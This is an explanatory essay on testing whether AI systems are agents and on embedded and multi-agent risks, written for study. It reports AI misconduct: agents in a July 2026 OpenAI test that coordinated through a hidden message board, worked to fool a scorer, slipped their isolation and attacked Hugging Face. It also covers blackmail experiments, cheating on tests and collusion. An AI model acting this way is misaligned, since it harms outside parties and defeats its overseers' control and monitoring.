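In another run, the system moved toward one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one. It looked like a device until the researchers considered agents whose goals could change, and then it looked like an agent. The conclusion therefore depends on which explanations the observer compares.

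"If the room is colder than the setting, heat it" describes a thermostat as a device, and "keep the room close to the setting" describes it as an agent. The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays near 50%.

### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this calculation depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, so it might pass as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy on finding that its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

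Their example of an agent is a mouse standing on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. By going right the mouse gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

and by going left it gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to find this out, it will go left. The chance to find out is part of the test, since no agent can adapt to a change it has no way of knowing about.

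Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It uses the results of many such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can use it to discover where the agents are instead of assuming it, as safety analyses usually do.

If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler that runs off the same switch, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

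Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is fixed once training ends. This would generally rule out the CoinRun network, even though it is good at dodging enemies. Agents built from language models are harder to classify because they can adapt without retraining. The ticket agent, for example, would probably stop using the refund tool if its context included a note that the tool now charges customers instead of paying them.

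### How well does the goal predict?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They pick a candidate goal and predict how systems pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else about them as possible. They then find the level at which these predictions best fit the real system's behavior. The score is how much better those predictions are than random guessing.

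Suppose that a room is equally often too cold and too warm, and that a thermostat with a loose wire makes the right choice between heating and not heating 80% of the time. The candidate goal is to move the temperature towards the setting. The best prediction gives the right choice a probability of 80%, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A thermostat that works perfectly scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A thermostat stuck on is right half the time by luck and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give a mouse 0.19 if it heads for its cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does. A thermostat wired backwards would also score 0.69, because nothing misses a target every time by accident, though they mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

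The score is lower when the goal is easy to reach. One experiment in a grid world with a cliff enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each size. The policy's score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. People judge one another in a similar way. Arriving at a small mountain village is better evidence that someone meant to go there than arriving somewhere in France.

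| Question | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better described as an agent or a device? | About 50% each | Device, following the rule "always heat" |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No, unless one includes its designers | No |
| How well does the goal of reaching the set temperature predict it? | 0.69, the maximum | 0 |

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the candidate goal is "the heater is on", the stuck thermostat gets the maximum score. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, just as the twitching robot in the debate about coherence maximised a utility function made to fit its twitches. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals about the world outside the system, and think scoring a language model on the text it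 writes would reveal little. A low score may also mean only that the chosen variables left out the system's goal.

The score also applies only to the conditions tested. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" would have predicted the network's moves about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton's test does, might distinguish true goals from such coincidences.

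### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

The three tests disagree about the thermostat, even though anyone can take one apart and see how it works. Learning more about the thermostat would not settle the disagreement, because the tests check for different things. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

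On a standard account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it perceives. Deciding whether a thermostat meets these conditions requires a choice about each one. The boundary could go around the plastic box alone or around the box and the heater. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes, since it looks more like an intermediate cause if one includes the person who turned the dial. Attributing a goal requires choosing which goals count, because even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be said to have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never does, so whether it adapts depends on which kind of change counts.

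Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they admit that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no formal definition of a frame. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the police have good reasons to measure it relative to the road. Researchers can likewise choose a frame that suits what they need to predict or control, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing. Researchers who want to know whether the ticket agent might send an unauthorised refund should draw the boundary around the model and its scaffold. If they want to know why the agent prefers closing tickets to solving problems, they should also include the developers who trained it.

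### Separating effort from ability

A thermostat that is right 80% of the time has a loose wire, not divided loyalties. A score based on results alone can't tell the difference. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of its ability a model actually uses on the task in hand:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

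A model scores 0 if it performs no better than chance and 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are limited.

In the tasks, models used text commands to handle toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so averaging several readings gave a better estimate. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over a random pair, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

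The researchers tested what a model could do by giving it the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and ran 10,000 simulations of how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size. Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, or to do all of this with unknown heights. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

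Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short in the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then continued without doing so.

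Models with greater ability were not necessarily more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. The ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but it still performed below its ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

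Long conversations can also make models perform worse, so the researchers checked whether this explained the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they attempted the whole task on their own, so length was not the main cause.

The interpretation faces a harder problem, because the study measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have also trained them to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that trained goal very effectively. The models are also several generations old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's replies. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at finishing difficult work but worse at staying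 within its authority, suggests that lack of effort is no longer the main concern with the strongest models.

### Looking for the goal inside

A system can also fail to reach a goal because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Someone who walks to a restaurant without knowing it has closed is still trying to get dinner. To detect this kind of failure, a researcher needs some access to how the system represents its surroundings.

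In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with published parameters, pursues goals. They gave the model a complete map of a grid as text, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The main test comprised 3,000 runs, with ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ten attempts at each grid.

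The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. It almost always chose a best move in open grids, and did so about two thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system that responds to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added keys to the task. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. The maze agent that hoarded useless keys had learned to do so from its own rewards, but GPT-OSS-20B may have learned the association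 from text written by people.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to study the model's internal state. A probe is a small program trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Their best probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. The map it recovered was blurred, but it usually put the model's position and the goal within two squares of the right place.

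Arghal and colleagues then judged each move against this recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison with chance. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring a player closer to a goal that lies diagonally, so even a badly wrong map would make many moves look sensible. The share was 88.4% in the most open grids where the model made mistakes, and 37.4% in mazes, where a move is less likely to look sensible by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than the recovered one. This changed when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but doing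 so makes any move easier to justify.

The researchers used another probe to look for plans. Just before the model gave its answer, the probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, though guessing would succeed in only 0.1%. The network therefore contains some information about future moves, but it is less certain that the network uses it. Altering the activations directly changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The study provides some evidence of a world model and a short plan, but it doesn't establish that the network searches through options, as the learned optimisation hypothesis proposes.

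### Characters that a model plays

A language model learns from text by and about millions of people with different goals, so it is unclear whose goal a test would detect. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, which can continue a story about an honest character or a dishonest one equally well. On this view, the characters may be agents, but their goals don't belong to the model, just as people's goals don't belong to the laws of physics.

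Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of something without having settled on any object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, in which case there is no fact about which object it had in mind.

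If a model is playing a role, its apparent goals should change with its context, and it should behave badly when the context calls for a character who would. The blackmail experiments may have supplied such a context, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it took the situation to be real, which would be unexpected if it knew it was acting. Shanahan and colleagues warned that even a system playing a character who wants to survive could do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account.

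Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) gives training a larger role. On this account, a language model learns to portray many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Users therefore deal with a fairly stable character whose traits carry over between situations. Anthropic uses this to explain why a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. An untrustworthy character would cheat, so rewarding cheating strengthened that character. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that cheating no longer implied a bad character.

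On this account, a system that learns narrow misconduct in training should also misbehave elsewhere, because it has acquired a bad trait. If a company rewards the ticket agent for closing tickets without solving them, the agent may become the kind of employee who also falsifies reports. This prediction is easy to check, but the evidence is mixed, since the tests with planted flaws in text-based games found no such consistency between settings.

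### Errors without a direction

The simulator and persona accounts both assume that a model's behaviour is coherent, at least while it plays one character. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, questions this assumption. They divide a model's errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them, and define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

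Suppose the ticket agent should refund $30. If it pays $50 on each of four attempts, its average squared error is 400, and all of it is bias. If it pays $10 twice and $50 twice, its average squared error is also 400, but its average payment is $30, so all of the error is variance. An agent with the wrong goal would be expected to make the first kind of error, while the second kind looks more like confusion.

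Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. If so, it would be less urgent to guard against hidden long-term plans and more urgent to limit what any single action can do and to check important decisions more than once.

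A failure can be incoherent in this sense and still be planned, because incoherence measures only how unpredictable the failure is across attempts. If a harmful act either happens or doesn't, and happens in a share p of attempts, the same arithmetic gives an incoherence of 1 − p. The blackmail that Claude Opus 4 attempted in 96% of runs would be only 4% incoherent. An act that occurs in one run out of a hundred would be 99% incoherent, even if the model planned it carefully that one time.

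### Does agent language hide the mechanism?

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object to the whole vocabulary of agency. They argue that a language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing specific to that description. They call the appearance of agency an "agentic facade", convincing and often useful, behind which the model completes patterns it learned from data. They also argue that the words mislead research, because people try to engineer vaguely defined mental states instead of improving the mathematics.

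One reply, based on Dennett's criterion, is that agent language is worth using when it predicts behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, which plays well without any search by reacting to the position on the board. A full description of its mechanism would be a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, from which a human reader could not predict its next move. The reader could predict a good deal from the short description "It wants to win at Go". Similarly, nobody could have found out by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's parameters that it would look for hidden test answers, but someone who supposed that it was trying to pass the tests might have guessed.

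Gardner and Baulin accept that agent language is a useful heuristic, so the disagreement is mostly about its drawbacks. These are clearest when a system behaves oddly. The goal in the prompt does not explain why GPT-OSS-20B went to a useless key. To explain that, researchers have to consider what the model learned from text and how it represents the grid, which is the kind of investigation Gardner and Baulin want more of. Agent language tends to work best when a system is competent, but safety researchers also need to understand incompetent behavior.

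If they are right, we should expect models to fail when a situation departs from the patterns in their training data, without any goal behind the failure. They also expect people to misjudge the models. Users may trust a system too much because it seems to understand them, and it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. A manager who believes that the ticket agent understands the refund policy may stop checking its refunds. But a manager who gives the agent unrestricted access to the company's accounts because it is "only multiplying numbers" could lose just as much money.

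## The boundary: what modelling one separate agent leaves out

The formal model draws a clean boundary between an agent and its environment. That fits a person playing a video game, but the ticket agent is a program on the company's own computers. Engineers can copy it, edit it, or run it a thousand times on an invented complaint to see what it will do. It also deals with customers, rival companies and, increasingly, agents that work for those customers.

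### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself. AIXI, the ideal agent of formal theory, is in Alexei's position. It considers every environment that a computer could run, but is itself uncomputable.

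Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents like Emmy, and they describe four overlapping problems that stand in the way. One is decision theory, or what it means for such an agent to choose. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. An outsider just compares the results. But an agent that can read its own program may work out in advance which bill it will take, and then it has to ask what would follow from an action that it certainly won't perform. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given an action A breaks down:

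P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A) = 0/0.

An agent that reasons by proof can fail in a stranger way. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. If it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it takes the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Finding the proof would therefore make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem this guarantees that a proof exists. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5.

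An agent can also do worse because other people can predict it. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's games, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, so if she shows every low card, he knows that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents. To get the better average, she has to keep low cards hidden, even though showing one would save her 25 cents. An agent faces the same problem whenever other people can read its program.

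The problem of embedded world-models arises because the agent is smaller than the world it models. A complete model would have to include the agent, and so the model itself. Standard theories of learning assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one. If it doesn't, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping an unfinished road whose builders can see the map and want to prove it wrong. The ticket agent could face a milder version of this problem if it published a forecast that Tuesday would be quiet and every customer then wrote in that day.

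Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to something more capable than oneself, such as an improved successor. Suppose the ticket agent has to set up its own replacement and tells it that a problem is solved when the customer stops writing. That test worked well enough for the old agent, but a more capable one may discover that customers also stop writing when it blocks their addresses. The old agent designs its successor, but the successor is better at finding loopholes in the instructions.

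Subsystem alignment is the same difficulty inside a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may need money, and may create a sub-agent concerned only with making money. The sub-agent could propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. An agent may also create such a sub-agent by accident when it searches a large space of solutions, which is the worry behind the learned optimisation hypothesis.

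Demski and Garrabrant argue that the theory cannot yet explain how an agent decides to take a $10 bill from a table. They do not expect intelligent machines to leave it there. People take it without difficulty, and the ticket agent surely would too. But the gap in the theory weakens the results about ideal agents, because an argument about AIXI may depend on AIXI being outside its world, which no real agent can be.

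### Several agents that each do their job

Even a perfect theory of Emmy would describe only one agent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe what can go wrong between several agents, excluding risks that would arise in much the same way with only one. They sort the failures by whether the agents want the same thing and whether people want them to cooperate.

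Agents that share a goal can still fail through miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, which they describe as the Indian convention. Both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing each model only among drivers that follow the same convention would not have revealed the problem.

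Conflict, in their broad sense, covers any case in which agents with different goals end up with a result that they could have improved for some without making it worse for others. It doesn't require hostility. Suppose 100 customers each have an agent that faithfully serves them, and the company answers tickets in random order. An agent can file one ticket for its customer or five copies of it, and the customer waits until the company reaches the first copy. On average, her place in the queue is:

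| | Everyone else files one | Everyone else files five |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent files one | 50.5 | 248.5 |
| Her agent files five | 17.5 | 83.5 |

She gets an answer sooner if her agent files five, whatever the others do. If every agent does the same, the average place goes from 50.5 to 83.5 and everybody waits longer, even though each agent has done what its owner wanted. This is why Hammond and colleagues say that aligning agents with their users is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. In tests where language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

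Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, so whether cooperation counts as a success or a failure depends on the setting. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and where two stations competed, the software raised their margins over the wholesale price by 28%. Such programs may learn that high prices are profitable without being told to collude or sending each other messages. A researcher who studied only one station's software would see a program that was good at making money.

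### General intelligence in pieces

A group of agents can also have abilities that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current safety methods, such as training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, were designed for a single powerful system. The 2024 count of papers from three leading AI companies supports this claim, since it found none about the safety of several AI systems interacting. These methods still work on each member of a group, but they may not cover abilities that only the group has.

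According to their patchwork hypothesis, general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report. It asks a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract figures from them, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. None of the four could produce the report alone. Companies would move towards such arrangements because a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared standards for communication between agents would make the specialists easier to combine.

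The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice it, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that settle into close and lasting cooperation.

They support their argument with the fact that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR's later estimates are several times that. The more one model can do, the less it needs specialists to fill its gaps. The financial example also depends on what counts as one agent. A language model with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code is one agent with three tools, and it could write the same report. The economic argument is more durable, since a company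 may prefer cheap specialists even when one expensive model could do everything.

Their proposed safeguards come in four layers. The most distinctive is the design of the market in which agents deal with one another. Agents would work in a closed environment with controlled connections to the outside, under identities tied to legal owners. They would put down deposits that they lose for misconduct, and automatic brakes would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. An agent might also pay for the trouble it causes others, for example through a fee that rises as it adds more near-copies of existing entries to a shared database. A similar fee on duplicate tickets would solve the customers' queueing problem.

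The other layers are minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring of the network, and outside regulation through liability, insurance and international agreements. Shutting down one agent in a network does not stop the work it has already delegated, so Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to trace and halt those tasks too.

They acknowledge several weaknesses. The less a closed market can affect the world, the safer it is, but also the less valuable. People who approve important actions could be overwhelmed or manipulated. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, and anyone who took over the central controls could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Many of the measures do not exist yet.

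The scheme also relies on the layers failing in different circumstances. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, all four miss one in 10,000, but if they all miss the same events, they still miss one in ten. Such shared failures are a real possibility when the same few language models do the work, monitor it and judge disputes about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

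In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate reports on the incident on 26 August. The investigators' report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

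OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone and retrieve a piece of data from a target program using one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that the flaw did not allow this in 30–40% of the programs. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system.

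About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the data the test required, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They organised large projects to fool this scorer. Those projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which some 700 agents took part, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

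The agents divided the labour in ways that nobody had designed. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they also duplicated work and got into conflicts. Some found agents that had little budget left and recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own results. Of the 533 agents active on the board shortly before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

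Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI found agents had already left notes for one another during training runs in May. In early July, OpenAI investigated an outage that the agents had caused, wiped their message board and restarted the tests, but the agents built a new board. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* adds that OpenAI acknowledged its researchers had not understood the wider meaning of what they had found.

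The investigators had good access but only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information. They could not read all of the roughly 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They did not notice it lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

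### One agent, many agents or a faulty test?

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* that researchers essentially triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks. This explains why so many agents tried to cheat at the same time, but much less about why they cooperated or why hundreds of them joined an attack on an outside company. The notes from May also show that agents were communicating before this round of tests began. Impossible tasks are common outside laboratories too, since customers ask for refunds they can't have and managers set deadlines that nobody can meet. An agent that responds to such a task by attacking a third party has a fault, and a test without impossible tasks would not have revealed it.

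One could instead regard the whole group as a single agent. About 95% of its members were copies of one research model, and all or nearly all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They pursued a common aim and could change direction together within hours. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by their willingness to make sacrifices for the group. Dennett's criterion justifies treating the board as an agent that wanted to fool the scorer, because doing so predicts the general course of events quite well.

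Treating the copies as a single agent predicts the details badly. The copies had different tasks, budgets and information, so they had to ask, bargain and persuade. One recruiter told an agent that it had already spoiled its own chances, so it would lose nothing by helping, while the result could save hundreds of others. A single agent would not need to argue with itself. Recruiters also looked for agents with little left to lose, so the sacrifices were smaller than they sound, but a purely selfish agent would still have had no reason to help.

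Treating the group as many interacting agents best explains the scale of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. Some experiments were impossible in principle for one agent. For instance, to learn what happened when a run ended, one agent had to finish its run and leave information for another to read. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this cooperation is closest to collusion, because the agents' aims were compatible and their designers had wanted them kept apart.

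This explanation also has limits. One agent made two of the early breakthroughs in the attack, so a lone agent might have done serious damage, though that agent was apparently working on a request from the board. Interaction also does not explain why almost every agent was willing to join, which requires looking at the training they shared. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the scope of the inquiry did not include the origin of the behaviour.

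Each explanation implies a different fix. OpenAI has focused on the boundary, with stricter limits on internet access and better isolation between agents. It also plans to monitor the agents' written reasoning more closely. Reading one agent's reasoning at a time would miss part of the danger. To reconstruct the attack, the investigators had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, and many messages made little sense on their own.

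The incident only partly supports the patchwork hypothesis. The group achieved more than its members could alone, but these were copies of capable general models that divided up the work, not specialists that made up for one another's gaps. The incident also shows how hard it is to build the first proposed safeguard. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents but failed, even though it controlled the system completely.

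### Harm without a harmful goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an aim that someone could object to. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a kind of failure that may involve no such aim. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* is about processes that tend to continue to completion no matter which agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times on the way. Someone could learn where the group would end up without studying any particular walker.

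Critch's main example of a harmful process begins with companies that use AI to automate their management. These companies work faster and more cheaply than their competitors, so the competitors do the same. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and the trade becomes too quick and complicated for people to understand or regulate. Over time, the companies use up resources people need to survive, though none of them aims to harm anyone. A company that held back would lose its business to one that didn't, and the process would continue without it.

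The customers' queue has the same structure on a small scale. If one customer switches to a more considerate agent that files a single ticket, she falls to 248th place on average and the queue is hardly any shorter. An engineer could inspect all 100 agents and find no fault in any of them. The agent assumption leads researchers to examine the agents, but the problem comes from the rule that rewards extra tickets.

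Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even where they have few formal rights. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

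The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more workers. People might lose control of their future permanently without any AI system seizing power. Each step could even be popular, since it would make something cheaper or better.

The argument rests on analogies and on a strong assumption about how much human work AI will replace. Citizens of some oil-rich countries, such as Norway, have kept a great deal of control over their governments. People could also own the machines and live on the income, as shareholders do now. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that ownership depends on laws, and laws depend on governments that might no longer need most of their citizens. It is hard to judge how far this would go, because no society has tried to run without human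 labour.

A more hopeful reply is that aligned agents could help people escape such processes. An agent that really served its owner would warn her where events were heading and look for a way out with other people's agents. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could search through more possible agreements than human negotiators can, mediate between the parties, and monitor compliance. The 100 customers' agents could agree to file one ticket each, which would bring the average place back from 83.5 to 50.5. Each would still be tempted to cheat, since a lone cheat gets an average place of 17.5, so they would need a way to check on one another.

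If the agents were copies of the same model, they might not need to negotiate. Each could reason that the others would probably decide as it did, so it was really choosing between everyone filing one ticket and everyone filing five. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and Demski and Garrabrant consider it one of the unsolved questions about copies.

On this reply, individual alignment is more valuable than Critch's examples might suggest, but still not sufficient. Companies and governments would also have aligned agents serving their interests. Better cooperation can also hurt outsiders, since agents that can reach and enforce an agreement about tickets can also agree to fix prices. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, an agent that negotiates faithfully for someone can obtain little once nobody needs anything from her.

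## Capable AI without a complete agent

An AI system needs a goal, a plan and a way to carry out the plan before it can empty a bank account or keep itself running. Several researchers have proposed building capable AI that lacks one of these, or has only a limited form of it, and leaving people to supply the rest. For instance, if the ticket agent could only recommend refunds, a manager would have to issue them.

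### Tools that propose while people act

The best-known proposal came from outside AI research. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he objected that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent with a utility function to maximise. He suggested that advanced AI could instead work like Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

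Karnofsky illustrated the difference between an agent and a tool with two short programs. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation, including the action's probable results and which other actions scored well. Tool AI therefore keeps the world model and the planning but cannot carry out its plans. Because the program has no instruction to raise the score in the real world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone into following its advice. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake.

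He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which writers on AI risk usually imagined as an agent confined and allowed only to answer questions. Unlike such an oracle, which might want to escape, a tool would have no wants. It might also be so useful in designing safe agents that it made earlier theories on the subject unnecessary.

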